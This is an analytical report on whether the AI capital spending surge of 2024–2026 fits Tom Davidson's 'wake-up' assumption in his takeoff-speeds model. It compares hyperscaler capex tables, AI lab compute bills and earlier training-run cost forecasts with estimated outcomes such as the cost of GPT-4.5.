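# Whether the 2024–2025 AI capital spending boom is the wake-up that takeoff models predicted

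## What takeoff models mean by a wake-up

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from automating a modest share of cognitive work to automating all of it. Some researchers have built economic models to forecast when it will start and how long it will last. Each more capable AI system has tended to cost more to train than the one before, so modellers have to assume how fast spending on training can grow. In 2023, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), assumed that this spending would grow faster once investors and governments stopped underrating AI. He called the change "wake-up".

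Capital expenditure (capex) is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, servers, buildings and power equipment. At the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, it rose by more than half in both 2024 and 2025, and faster still in 2026. Whether this boom is the event Davidson had in mind depends on his model's assumptions, which are more specific, and in places more modest, than the word "wake-up" suggests.

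### Why spending drives takeoff

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures takeoff as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He builds on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" framework, which estimates how many FLOP (single arithmetic operations) it would take to train an AI with human-level abilities.

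Better algorithms get more out of each operation, and Davidson counts that gain as if it were extra computation. If an algorithm from 2025 needs a tenth of the arithmetic that a 2020 algorithm needed for the same result, one FLOP in 2025 is worth ten. The adjusted total is effective compute. Davidson follows it in the largest training run, the single most expensive computation that anyone has used to train one AI model:

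effective compute in the largest training run = algorithmic efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Because the three terms multiply, their growth rates add. Faster growth in any one of them speeds up the whole.

The effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude (OOMs, factors of ten), and he finds anything from one to eight plausible. Dividing the gap in OOMs by the yearly growth of effective compute in OOMs gives the length of takeoff. In his simplest calculation, effective compute grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year at first and about 0.4 later, for an average near 0.5, so a gap of four OOMs takes about eight years. His Full Takeoff Model, which simulates the whole economy, also includes the contribution of partly capable AI to research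 and output, and this lowers the best guess to five years.

Davidson estimates that just after wake-up, spending on the largest training run grows at 97% a year, algorithmic efficiency at 31%, and computation per dollar at 23% (doubling in about three years). Spending therefore accounts for nearly two thirds of the combined growth.

Davidson expected a jump in spending because he thought investment in AI was small relative to its potential economic value. He believed that AI systems well short of full human ability could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world GDP. By comparison, his full *Takeoff speeds report* puts the AI chip market at about $20 billion, research on AI chips at a few billion dollars, and spending on people who write AI software at $10 billion to $100 billion a year. He granted that investors and governments already knew AI mattered, but he thought they were not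 spending as if they believed it could add trillions to GDP. Once the leaders of powerful states, militaries and big technology companies did believe it, he expected investment to grow as fast as physically possible until it reached trillions of dollars a year.

Davidson thought this would happen, at the latest, when AI actually produces value on that scale, and that impressive demonstrations would probably bring it on much earlier. The money could come from AI companies reinvesting their revenue or from outsiders convinced by the demonstrations. He didn't model either source, and instead wrote a rule with a trigger and a consequence.

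### The wake-up condition

The trigger, or wake-up condition, is that AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. Davidson offers the number as his current best guess.

A cognitive task, for him, is any part of a job that happens in the brain or that someone could do remotely. A plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts, and the work with the wrench does not. Each task has a weight equal to its share of everything people earned in 2020:

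weight of task T = pay that all workers earned while doing T ÷ pay that all workers earned

"Readily" is a fairly strict condition. Organisations must find it profitable to do the engineering and rearrange their workflows, and they must be able to finish within a year if they make it a priority. Automating a task, rather than just being able to perform it, also requires enough chips to run enough copies of the AI to replace everyone now doing the work.

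Davidson converts the condition into money. World GDP was about $100 trillion and roughly half of it went to labour, so automating 1% of cognitive tasks would be worth about $500 billion a year. At that rate, automating 6% would be worth about $3 trillion a year. Estimates at the time put the AI market at $10 billion to $100 billion, which he took as a sign that AI could then readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks.

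The $3 trillion refers to what AI could do if firms deployed it wherever that was profitable, which Davidson distinguishes from what firms have actually deployed. The condition could therefore have been met even if AI revenue is far below $3 trillion. Nobody can observe this potential directly, and Davidson concedes that most quantities of this kind are not straightforward to measure. The evidence on whether AI had reached 6% by 2024 or 2025 is indirect and open to dispute.

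Davidson's reasons for expecting a wake-up concern what people believe, as when an investor is convinced by a demonstration or a board by sales figures, but the trigger in his simulation depends on what AI can do. The model treats the two as coinciding, since everyone wakes up at the 6% threshold. Real investors could start spending more years before AI reaches that level, because they extrapolate or are wrong, and they could also wait for years afterwards.

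### The wake-up response

Once AI meets the condition, several kinds of spending speed up together. Davidson derives the growth rates in the part of the *Takeoff speeds report* on rising AI investment. The rates are continuous, so a quantity growing at 22% multiplies by *e*^0.22, or about 1.25, each year, and one growing at 97% multiplies by about 2.6.

| Quantity | Growth before wake-up | Growth after wake-up |
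|---|---|---|
| World spending on AI computation | about 20% | 22%, doubling about every three years |
| Share of it going to the largest training run | about 55% until 2030, then flat | 75% until it reaches a ceiling |
| Spending on the largest training run | about 75% until 2030, then in step with world supply | 97%, later 22% |
| Hardware R&D | about 4% | 17% |
| Software R&D labour | about 20% | 25% |

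The "before" figures in the first three rows are conversions of Davidson's forecasts for 2022 to 2030. He expected the world's stock of suitable computation to grow about fivefold by 2030, and the cost of the largest training run to rise 400-fold, from about $10 million (an estimate for Google's 2022 language model PaLM) to about $4 billion. The share of that stock going to the largest run would then have to rise about 80-fold.

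World spending on AI computation hardly accelerates, because Davidson thought that after wake-up chip production, and no longer willingness to pay, would limit spending. He looked for cases of an industry expanding under extreme demand and found three that seemed somewhat informative: the recent revenue growth of the chip manufacturer TSMC, munitions output in the Second World War, and the time needed to build a chip factory. The midpoints of the ranges he drew from them average about 22%. Anything below 10% or above 40% would have surprised him.

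A rise of more than 50% in a year is a continuously compounded rate above 40%, so hyperscaler capex has grown faster than the top of Davidson's range. But his "dollars" are a count of chips, and he deliberately excludes the higher prices that a rush of buyers would cause, whereas capex includes those prices, along with land, buildings and power. Davidson also noted that the market for AI chips was already growing at about 30% before any wake-up, probably by taking factory capacity from other kinds of chip. He did not expect that growth to last once AI chips made up most of production.

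The share of the world's computation going to the largest run can rise quickly because a company can increase it without anyone building a new factory. Davidson put the realistic ceiling at about 10%, which might mean 30% of all suitable chips working on one model for four months. In 2022 the largest run was three to four orders of magnitude below that ceiling, and he expected the gap to shrink to one or two by 2030 as training runs grew. He worried that a single buyer could take most of a year's output from TSMC or the chip designer Nvidia and make the largest run a hundred times larger in one step.

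His documents disagree about how fast the share rises. In the summary he writes that it grows about threefold a year but gives the growth rate as 72%, which is only a doubling when compounded continuously. In the full *Takeoff speeds report* he first argues for one OOM every two years, a rate of about 110%, which is threefold growth. When he adds up the components, he uses about 75%, or 2.1-fold. His results are based on the lower figure. The 97% growth rate for spending on the largest run, or 2.6-fold, is the sum of 75% and 22%. In the summary, the total falls from 0.7 to 0.4 OOMs a year when the share stops rising, and a difference of 0.3 OOMs is a factor of two. A footnote there allows three years for the share to rise by one OOM, which would take only two at threefold growth. The "3X" may be left over from the earlier guess, or he may have rounded up the 2.6-fold growth in spending on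 the largest run.

That makes an early wake-up hard to see in training costs. In Davidson's model, spending on the largest run rises 2.1-fold a year before 2030 even without a wake-up. Over two years, that multiplies spending by 4.5, compared with 7 at the post-wake-up rate. Uncertainty about what any one model cost to train could easily exceed that difference. The rule produces an obvious break only after 2030, because Davidson assumes that from then until wake-up the largest run grows no faster than world chip supply.

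Research spending responds more sharply, but its effects take longer to appear. Growth in hardware R&D spending rises from about 4% to 17% a year, similar to the growth in American defence research between 1950 and 1962 (15%) and in Nvidia's research budget between 2016 and 2021 (19%). Davidson estimates from past data that each doubling of cumulative hardware research yields about five doublings of computation per dollar. But it takes about eight years for growth in that cumulative total to exceed 10% a year. Davidson worries that this is too slow, since research budgets might more than double at once before their growth levels off. Growth in software R&D spending rises only from about 20% to 25% a year, enough for algorithmic efficiency to double roughly every 2.2 years.

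### When the model expected it

Davidson was unsure of nearly every input, so he drew them at random 10,000 times and ran the model on each draw. Epoch AI, which wrote the code, published the results on a website it introduced in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The site's *Monte Carlo analysis* includes a distribution of wake-up years. Each column below ranks the simulations separately, so a row does not describe a single run.

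| Percentile | Wake-up | AI could readily automate 20% of tasks | AI could readily automate 100% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2024 | 2024 | 2025 |
| 10th | 2026 | 2027 | 2029 |
| 20th | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 |
| 50th | 2036 | 2038 | 2043 |
| 80th | 2055 | 2058 | 2070 |
| 90th | 2083 | 2088 | 2100 or later |

In Davidson's simulations, the median wake-up comes in 2036, a little under two years before the median start of takeoff. A wake-up in 2024 or 2025 would be among the earliest tenth, which makes it unlikely but possible given his inputs.

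Those inputs make the predicted dates later in at least two ways. Davidson redrew any set of inputs that implied AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy, which removes many of the earliest dates. The median draw also requires 10^36 FLOP to train AI that can do everything, using algorithms from the early 2020s. When he reran the simulations with a median of about 10^31, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033. Anyone who found the lower requirement more plausible in 2023 had reason to expect the wake-up sooner too. Later reruns with newer inputs also give earlier dates.

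### A jump that Davidson assumed

The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains wake-up as people seeing AI's economic potential and raising their investment. In the model, firms don't consider whether a training run will pay for itself. Davidson lists this among the framework's limitations. The model omits the incentives to invest in training and research and instead uses what he calls "hacky assumptions" about investment before and after wake-up. He says the investment growth rates are best described as "wild guesses" with some weakly relevant data behind them.

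The gap does not invalidate his estimate of how long takeoff lasts. When he varied the inputs one at a time, the growth rate of investment was not among the seven that mattered most. Those seven included the computation needed for full automation, the size of the effective FLOP gap and the returns to software research.

Davidson set the acceleration in spending by hand instead of deriving it from expected profit, which matters a great deal for interpreting the boom. It means his model can't be tested on whether firms with a given outlook spend a given amount. If spending did accelerate in 2024 and 2025, that agrees with his guess about the response but tells us little about whether AI had met the condition for a wake-up. His rule also slows growth at a ceiling but never makes investors pull money out because customers failed to appear.

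Epoch AI later tried to fill this gap with its Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, built to study, among other things, how much investment AI will attract and when. *GATE* (2025), the paper on the model, includes adjustment costs, which make it more expensive to expand the stock of computing hardware quickly. These costs give investors a reason to start building before they need the capacity, so spending can rise ahead of automation.

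### Three readings of the boom

Separating the condition from the response allows three explanations of the spending since 2024. More than one can be true, since investors who are right about a technology can still overpay for it.

On the first reading, the boom is an early wake-up, in which AI became capable enough for investors to see its potential and move to the faster path about a decade before Davidson's median date. This reading holds only if AI could readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks by 2024 or 2025 and spending rose above the path that forecasters expected without a wake-up.

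The boom may instead be a speculative overshoot, in which investors have paid for more capacity than AI can earn back and spending will fall. For this to be true, AI revenue must stay too low to cover the cost of the chips and buildings over their working lives, and lenders and shareholders must stop funding the difference.

Companies may instead be scaling up roughly as forecasters had projected for the years before AI automates much work, with the wake-up still to come. In that case, spending should be close to those projections, AI should still fall short of the 6% condition, and investment should have room to accelerate again when AI meets it.

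## What was spent on AI in 2024 and 2025

Few companies publish how much they spent on AI. Most report only their total capital expenditure, which includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. Analysts usually start from the hyperscalers' total, which is well documented, and estimate how much of it went to AI.

### The five largest spenders

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to infer how much these companies expect AI to raise productivity. The table gives the paper's figures in billions of dollars. The 2026 figures are forecasts from the first half of that year, based mostly on what the companies told investors.

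| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 |
| Growth in total | | −3% | 51% | 69% | 98% |

The total was almost flat between 2022 and 2023, then rose by $76 billion in 2024 and $155 billion in 2025. Amazon spent the most in every year and accounted for nearly a third of the 2025 increase. Alphabet accounted for the next largest share of that increase, $39 billion, followed by Meta with $33 billion.

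The timing of the growth differed between companies. Meta's spending grew 40% in 2024 and 84% in 2025, while Microsoft's growth fell from 58% to 45%. Oracle spent less in 2024 than in 2023 and then tripled its spending. Microsoft's apparent slowdown is partly due to its accounting year, which ends in June. Its 2025 figure therefore leaves out the second half of calendar 2025, when it spent another $49 billion.

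### Why published totals differ

Fiscal years also distort the total. Wachter and Wachter assign Microsoft's and Oracle's fiscal years to the calendar years in which they end, but their 2026 forecasts for both companies follow the calendar year. Their comparison of 2025 with 2026 therefore skips about half a year of spending at each company. The quarterly figures and growth rates in their appendix allow a rough correction, which puts calendar 2025 spending at about $83 billion for Microsoft and about $35 billion for Oracle. This raises the five-company total for 2025 from $381 billion to about $413 billion and lowers the forecast growth for 2026 from 98% to 83%.

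A second series, in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, supports the correction. Its figures are slightly higher throughout.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and Wachter | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 |
| Vanguard | 159 | 154 | 241 | 416 | 777 |
| Growth, Vanguard | | −3% | 56% | 73% | 87% |

Vanguard's figure for 2025 is within 1% of the calendar-year estimate, so fiscal years probably account for most of the gap between the two series. In both, growth gets faster each year from 2024 to 2026.

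Some tallies cover fewer companies. Bloomberg's total for 2025, which Axios reported in *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026), was $359 billion excluding Oracle. Without Oracle, the total in the first table is $360 billion.

Finance leases are harder to reconcile. A finance lease is a long-term rental that accountants treat much like a purchase. The company gets the servers or the building without paying the full price at the start, so its cash spending can understate what it has acquired. Amazon and Alphabet leave assets acquired this way out of their cash figures. Meta includes its lease repayments in its figure, and these came to about $2 billion in 2024 and $2.5 billion in 2025.

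The choice matters most for Microsoft. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a blogger's tally of quarterly results, reports growth rates that imply Microsoft spent about $35 billion in the third quarter of 2025, while Wachter and Wachter list $19.4 billion. They write that Microsoft's cash figure already includes finance leases, but a gap this wide suggests that it omits many of them. For all of 2024, Fitzgerald's total for the four largest companies works out to about $250 billion, compared with $219 billion in the first table. Leases and differing fiscal years could together explain the difference.

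Microsoft's guidance for 2026 appears to use the broader measure, so comparing it with a cash figure for 2025 exaggerates the growth in spending.

Oracle's reported spending is also too low because some of its customers pay in advance for the chips in its data centres or buy the chips themselves, and neither arrangement adds to Oracle's capex. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the true cost of the equipment going into those data centres could be 1.3 to 2 times the reported figure when construction peaks.

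Some companies outside the five also build their own data centres. They include xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, and the "neoclouds", specialist firms that rent out computers for AI work.

| Company | Capex in 2024 ($ billions) | Capex in 2025 ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| xAI | 5.6 | 12.7 |
| Crusoe | about 1 | about 4 |
| IREN | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Lambda | under 0.5 | about 1 |
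| Total | about 17 | about 41 |

Wachter and Wachter give the 2025 total as $38 billion in their main text, but the company figures in their appendix add up to $41 billion. The numbers for Crusoe and Lambda are the least reliable, since both companies are private and the estimates rely on press reports.

None of this spending overlaps with the hyperscalers' capex. When Microsoft rents computers from a neocloud under a service contract, it books the rent as an operating cost, and the neocloud books the purchase of the machines as capex. The two groups' combined total was about $243 billion for 2024 and $422 billion for 2025. The 2025 total rises to roughly $454 billion if Microsoft and Oracle are counted by calendar years rather than fiscal years. None of the ten companies is Chinese, so the world total is higher.

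### How much of it was for AI

The five-company total includes spending on Amazon's warehouses and delivery network, offices, and cloud services unrelated to AI. One way to exclude this spending is to treat the $150 billion the companies spent in 2023 as ordinary spending and count everything above that as AI spending. That gives $76 billion in 2024 and $231 billion in 2025, or 34% and 61% of the totals.

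The method is crude. The estimate could be too low, because some of the 2023 spending was already for AI, or too high, because ordinary cloud computing and Amazon's retail business probably needed more investment after 2023. If half of the 2023 spending was for AI and non-AI spending stayed at its 2023 level, AI's share would be 67% in 2024 and 80% in 2025.

Trade and construction statistics suggest that most of the extra $231 billion went into computing rather than warehouses. In an analysis covering the first half of 2025, the asset manager PIMCO found that US imports of servers and chips had risen by $180 billion since 2023, and spending on data-centre buildings by about $16 billion. Together, these increases equal about 85% of the $231 billion. The comparison is rough because other companies import servers too and the periods don't match exactly.

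Amazon is the main reason to doubt the higher shares. It made up more than a third of the 2023 total, and Fitzgerald puts the ten-year trend for the cloud division's share of Amazon's capex at 44%. If that is about right for 2023, more than half of Amazon's capex that year was not for cloud computing, let alone AI. Even in the third quarter of 2026, the cloud division accounted for only $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion, or 65%.

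The best estimates are therefore that AI accounted for about a third of capex in 2024 and about three fifths in 2025, though the true shares could be further above these estimates than below them. The growth rate of AI capex is less certain than the amount. AI capex tripled in 2025 if none of the 2023 spending was for AI, and doubled if half of it was. Either way, it grew faster than total capex, which rose 69%.

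Davidson's model covers chips, so the cost of buildings and power lines also has to be subtracted. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that chips, networking and storage make up about two thirds of the cost of an AI data centre. Alphabet reported a similar split for the third quarter of 2026, when about 65% of its infrastructure spending went on servers and networking equipment. Two thirds of the central estimates is about $50 billion of AI equipment in 2024 and $150 billion in 2025. Davidson put the AI chip market at about $20 billion in his 2023 report.

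### What the AI laboratories spent

OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from the hyperscalers. Their compute bills are a separate measure of AI spending and are closer to the training costs used in takeoff models.

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it filed to list its shares. Its compute costs cover fees to cloud providers, data-centre rent and running costs, equipment leases and energy, as CNA reported in *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). In 2024, Anthropic had revenue of $386 million and an operating loss of $2.98 billion. Its total costs were therefore about $3.4 billion, and its compute costs must have been lower.

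Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion on inference (running finished models for customers), for a total of $6.8 billion. Sacra, which tracks private companies, reports $4.4 billion for the first nine months of the year. Epoch's higher full-year figure is plausible because Anthropic's bill was rising quickly.

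OpenAI's bill was larger, though the evidence is less direct. The journalist Ed Zitron made its audited accounts for 2025 public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. Drawing on those accounts, Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI's costs were $34 billion and that close to half went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. That puts the payments to Microsoft at just under $17 billion. This is only a rough guide to OpenAI's spending on compute, because some of the money may have paid for other things and OpenAI had other suppliers.

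These amounts total about $24 billion, or 6% of the five hyperscalers' capex in 2025. The comparison understates the laboratories' importance, because their spending covers one year of rent, while the hyperscalers' capex covers the full price of assets that last several years.

Adding the $24 billion to the capex total would count some spending twice. If Amazon spends $10 billion on a data centre in 2025 and Anthropic rents it for the next five years, the $10 billion is already in Amazon's capex, and Anthropic's rent repays Amazon for the same data centre. Much of what the laboratories spend follows this pattern. Anthropic has committed at least $110 billion to Amazon, $114.5 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft over the next seven to ten years, according to CNA.

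The overlap is only partial, because Anthropic also has contracts with suppliers that are not in any of the capex totals above. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) lists about $161 billion in rent for equipment leased from the chip company Broadcom and up to $44.6 billion for the data-centre firm Nscale. A full count of AI investment would add the cost of the equipment behind those deals, counted in the year the owner buys it.

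Anthropic's computing bill has since grown much faster than hyperscalers' capital spending. It reached $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than four times as much as in the same months of 2025, and more than half of it came in the third quarter. Sacra notes that Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing at higher prices, so the amount of computing grew by less than the bill.

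Tom's Hardware estimates that most of Anthropic's compute spending went to training, research and internal use rather than serving customers. These took at least $1.2 billion of the $2.3 billion the company spent in the first half of 2025, and at least $5.9 billion of the $8.95 billion it spent in the first half of 2026.

### Share of the economy

Wachter and Wachter put the five companies' capex at 0.6% of US GDP in 2022, 0.8% in 2024 and 1.2% in 2025, with 2.4% forecast for 2026. Its share of all US private fixed investment rose from 4.3% in 2024 to 7.1% in 2025, and they forecast about 14% for 2026.

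These ratios are approximate because the companies spend all over the world and US GDP measures production in one country. Imports make the comparison worse. Axios explains that when Microsoft buys chips made in Taiwan, the purchase adds to investment in GDP, but an equal subtraction for imports cancels it. The boom has therefore added less to American growth than its size suggests. PIMCO estimates that it added about half a percentage point in the first half of 2025.

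World GDP is a better denominator for spending by global companies, and Davidson's model is also global. If world GDP is $100 trillion, the round figure Davidson uses, the five companies' capex was about 0.2% of it in 2024 and 0.4% in 2025, and the $755 billion forecast for 2026 would be about 0.8%. The true shares are somewhat lower because the world economy has grown since he chose that figure. The part of capex that was probably for AI was below 0.1% of world GDP in 2024 and a little over 0.2% in 2025. Davidson expected wake-up to raise investment to trillions of dollars a year, and spending in 2025 was well short of that.

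### Spending through late 2026

If the boom was an overshoot, spending had not begun to fall by the autumn of 2026. The four largest companies spent $210 billion in the third quarter, 22% more than in the second and 84% more than a year earlier. The table, in billions of dollars, combines Fitzgerald's figures with Microsoft's quarterly result from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

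| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Growth on a year earlier | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 118% | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 114% | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | about 30% | at least 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 80% | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 210 | 84% | at least 640 | 720–740 |

Microsoft's growth rate is inferred from the other figures. Microsoft was the only company whose guidance fell between July and October, from $175 billion to $170 billion. Chittum reports that the company blamed late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers and that its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Davidson expected a supply shortage to limit spending after wake-up, but a company in a speculative boom could face one too.

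Adding the earlier forecast of $65 billion for Oracle gives $785 billion to $805 billion for the five companies in 2026. That is above both the $755 billion that Wachter and Wachter expected in June and the $770 billion that Epoch AI projected the same month in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Growth for the full year is probably between 80% and 90%, judging by Vanguard's series and the third-quarter results, neither of which mixes definitions.

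Part of the increase comes from higher prices. When Meta raised its guidance by $10 billion in April, it cited more expensive components as one reason. Davidson's growth rates exclude such price rises.

The guidance seems to imply that growth is about to stop, probably because of a mismatch of definitions. Amazon's guidance refers to cash capex, while Fitzgerald includes Amazon's finance leases. The four companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves $205 billion to $225 billion for the fourth quarter, about the same as the third. But Alphabet would need to spend at least $63 billion in the fourth quarter and Meta at least $49 billion to reach their guidance ranges, and Microsoft expects to spend more than $50 billion. For the total to stay flat, Amazon's spending would have to drop by nearly 40%.

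Amazon told investors to expect "meaningfully more" spending in 2027, and Alphabet said its capex would "increase significantly" that year. Alphabet's forecast is supported by its purchase commitments, which rose from $332 billion at the end of March 2026 to $924 billion at the end of September, although they include energy and inventory as well as equipment for its own data centres. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the five companies will spend $1.09 trillion in 2027.

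The companies have less spare cash. Free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital spending, fell 70% from the year before to $62 billion for the four largest in the year to September.

Analysts expect hyperscaler capex to level off after 2027. In the consensus forecasts that Vanguard compiled, it reaches about $1.1 trillion that year, about seven times its 2023 level, and then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030.

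## Forecasts of training-run spending and what happened

Some of the best-known forecasts of AI timelines measure spending by the cost of the largest training run. That cost is hundreds of times smaller than a year of hyperscaler capex, and the two can move in opposite directions. Three of these forecasts state or imply what the largest run would cost in 2024 or 2025.

### What the forecasters expected

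In her 2020 report on biological anchors, Ajeya Cotra estimated when a company could afford the computation for transformative AI. She assumed that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion in 2020 dollars. The cost would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy, and then grow with that economy at 3% a year. At that pace, the largest run would cost nearly $6 billion in 2030 and reach 1% of GDP in the early 2040s.

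Hadshar explains in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that Cotra got these numbers by working backwards. Cotra estimated what companies would pay for a whole AI project if they could see that it might lead to transformative AI, and then how much of that budget would go on computation for the final training run. Hadshar and Davidson both give Cotra's doubling time as 2.5 years, perhaps to allow for slower growth later. That lowers the cost in 2030 to $4 billion, which is also Davidson's figure. In 2022 Cotra revised her inputs and thought a $1 billion run by 2025 less likely than she had before.

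That same year the Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), asking how much the computation for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The participants included 80 superforecasters, who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts on existential risks. Just over 30 superforecasters answered. Their median for 2024 was $35 million, and the top of their 90% range was only $70 million. Hadshar calculates that the superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2050 imply a doubling every 8.4 years, which would put the largest run of 2050 at about $300 million.

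Many of these forecasters took the cost of training runs at the time and multiplied it by a modest factor. They made their last updates at the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They may also have overlooked secret runs, which counted under the rules. Cotra thought the largest run would probably be unreleased and two to eight times as expensive as the largest published one, but even an eightfold adjustment would raise $35 million only to $280 million. The tournament's experts came about an order of magnitude closer to Cotra than these forecasters did.

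When Hadshar put the superforecasters' medians into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. The slow growth they forecast in training budgets was the biggest single cause of the shift.

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* has training-run spending rising from $10 million for PaLM in 2022 to $4 billion in 2030. Davidson gave no figure for 2024 or 2025, but a constant growth rate implies about $45 million in 2024 and $95 million in 2025. PaLM was a low starting point, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 in the same year at a cost of about $40 million in hardware and energy. The same growth rate from GPT-4 gives $180 million in 2024 and $380 million in 2025.

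| Forecast | Largest run in 2024 | Largest run in 2025 | Yearly growth after 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | about $530 million | $1 billion | 1.4-fold |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | $35 million | about $38 million | 1.1-fold |
| Davidson, 2023, starting from PaLM | about $45 million | about $95 million | 2.1-fold until 2030 |
| Davidson's growth rate, starting from GPT-4 | about $180 million | about $380 million | 2.1-fold until 2030 |

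Cotra's figure for 2024 is an interpolation. She expected the largest training run to cost about $80 million in 2021 and $1 billion in 2025, and a constant annual growth rate between the two gives $530 million for 2024.

### What the largest runs cost

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, is probably the best guide to the top of the market in 2024. OpenAI hasn't published its cost. Epoch AI estimated the size of the computing cluster from satellite images and other evidence, and combined it with the likely length of the run and the usual rental price of an Nvidia H100 chip. It put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, the run at 90 to 165 days, and the price at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric middle of each range gives:

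63,000 chips × 2,900 hours × $2.12 per chip-hour ≈ $390 million

Epoch's ranges span the 10th to the 90th percentile. If the three inputs are independent, there is roughly an 80% chance that the run cost between $200 million and $750 million. The run probably lasted from May to September 2024, so it should be compared with the forecasts for that year even though the model came out later.

The superforecasters' forecast was therefore too low by a factor of about 11, and GPT-4.5 probably cost more than they expected the largest run to cost in 2050. Davidson's path was too low by a factor of nine if it starts from PaLM, but only by a factor of about two if it starts from GPT-4. Cotra's interpolated figure was about a third too high, which is well within the uncertainty.

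Errors of a factor of two or three in either direction don't mean much, because the estimates define cost differently. The $40 million for GPT-4 covers energy and the wear on the hardware during the run, whereas the estimate for GPT-4.5 uses a rental price, which includes the owner's profit. Davidson thought AI companies could get computation for about a third of what he would pay to rent it, in which case his $4 billion run in 2030 might cost its developer only about $1 billion. Only the superforecasters' error is clearly too large to explain this way.

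The largest run of 2025 is harder to identify. OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-5, took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. A larger run would have taken longer, and Epoch thinks OpenAI chose not to wait because its competitors were close. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6, once the company had learned how to scale up post-training, the further training after a model's initial stage.

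Another company may have spent more than OpenAI on a single run that year. At $2 per chip-hour, a $1 billion run needs 500 million H100-hours, or about 170,000 H100s for four months. OpenAI had ten times the computing power needed for such a run at the end of 2025, and xAI had three times the amount needed in its two main data centres. Companies could evidently have afforded the run Cotra predicted. OpenAI seems to have had better uses for its chips, and it is uncertain whether any of its rivals did a run that large.

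The longer trend doesn't show whether a wake-up has taken place either. Epoch AI found that the cost of the final training run for frontier models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Davidson's growth rates before and after wake-up, 2.1-fold and 2.6-fold, both fall within that interval. If the trend continues, the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027, up to two years later than Cotra assumed.

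### From capex to one training run

The five largest hyperscalers spent $226 billion on capex in 2024, nearly 600 times the estimated cost of GPT-4.5. The two amounts are not directly comparable.

Only part of the capital spending went to AI equipment. That equipment lasts for years, while a training run uses it for a few months, so the relevant quantity is the total stock of chips rather than the year's purchases. Many companies share that stock. Each AI laboratory splits its portion between serving customers and research, and spends most of its research budget on things other than the final training run.

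The table traces the spending through to OpenAI, for which the evidence is best. It gives chip counts in H100-equivalents, which weight each AI chip by its computing power relative to an H100.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capex of the five hyperscalers | $226 billion | $381 billion |
| Part spent on AI equipment | about $50 billion | about $150 billion |
| AI chips sold worldwide by year-end (H100-equivalents) | about 7 million | about 20 million |
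| Chips OpenAI used at year-end (H100-equivalents) | about 400,000 | about 1.7 million |
| OpenAI's computing bill | about $7 billion | about $16 billion |
| Part spent on research and training | about $5 billion | about $9 billion |
| Final runs of released models | about $0.5 billion | uncertain |
| OpenAI's flagship run | about $0.4 billion (GPT-4.5) | less computation than GPT-4.5 (GPT-5) |

Most of the chip figures come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The figure of 7 million chips for 2024 follows from its estimate that the world's stock of chips tripled in 2025. Epoch estimates OpenAI's chip count from the electrical capacity of its data centres, which rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025.

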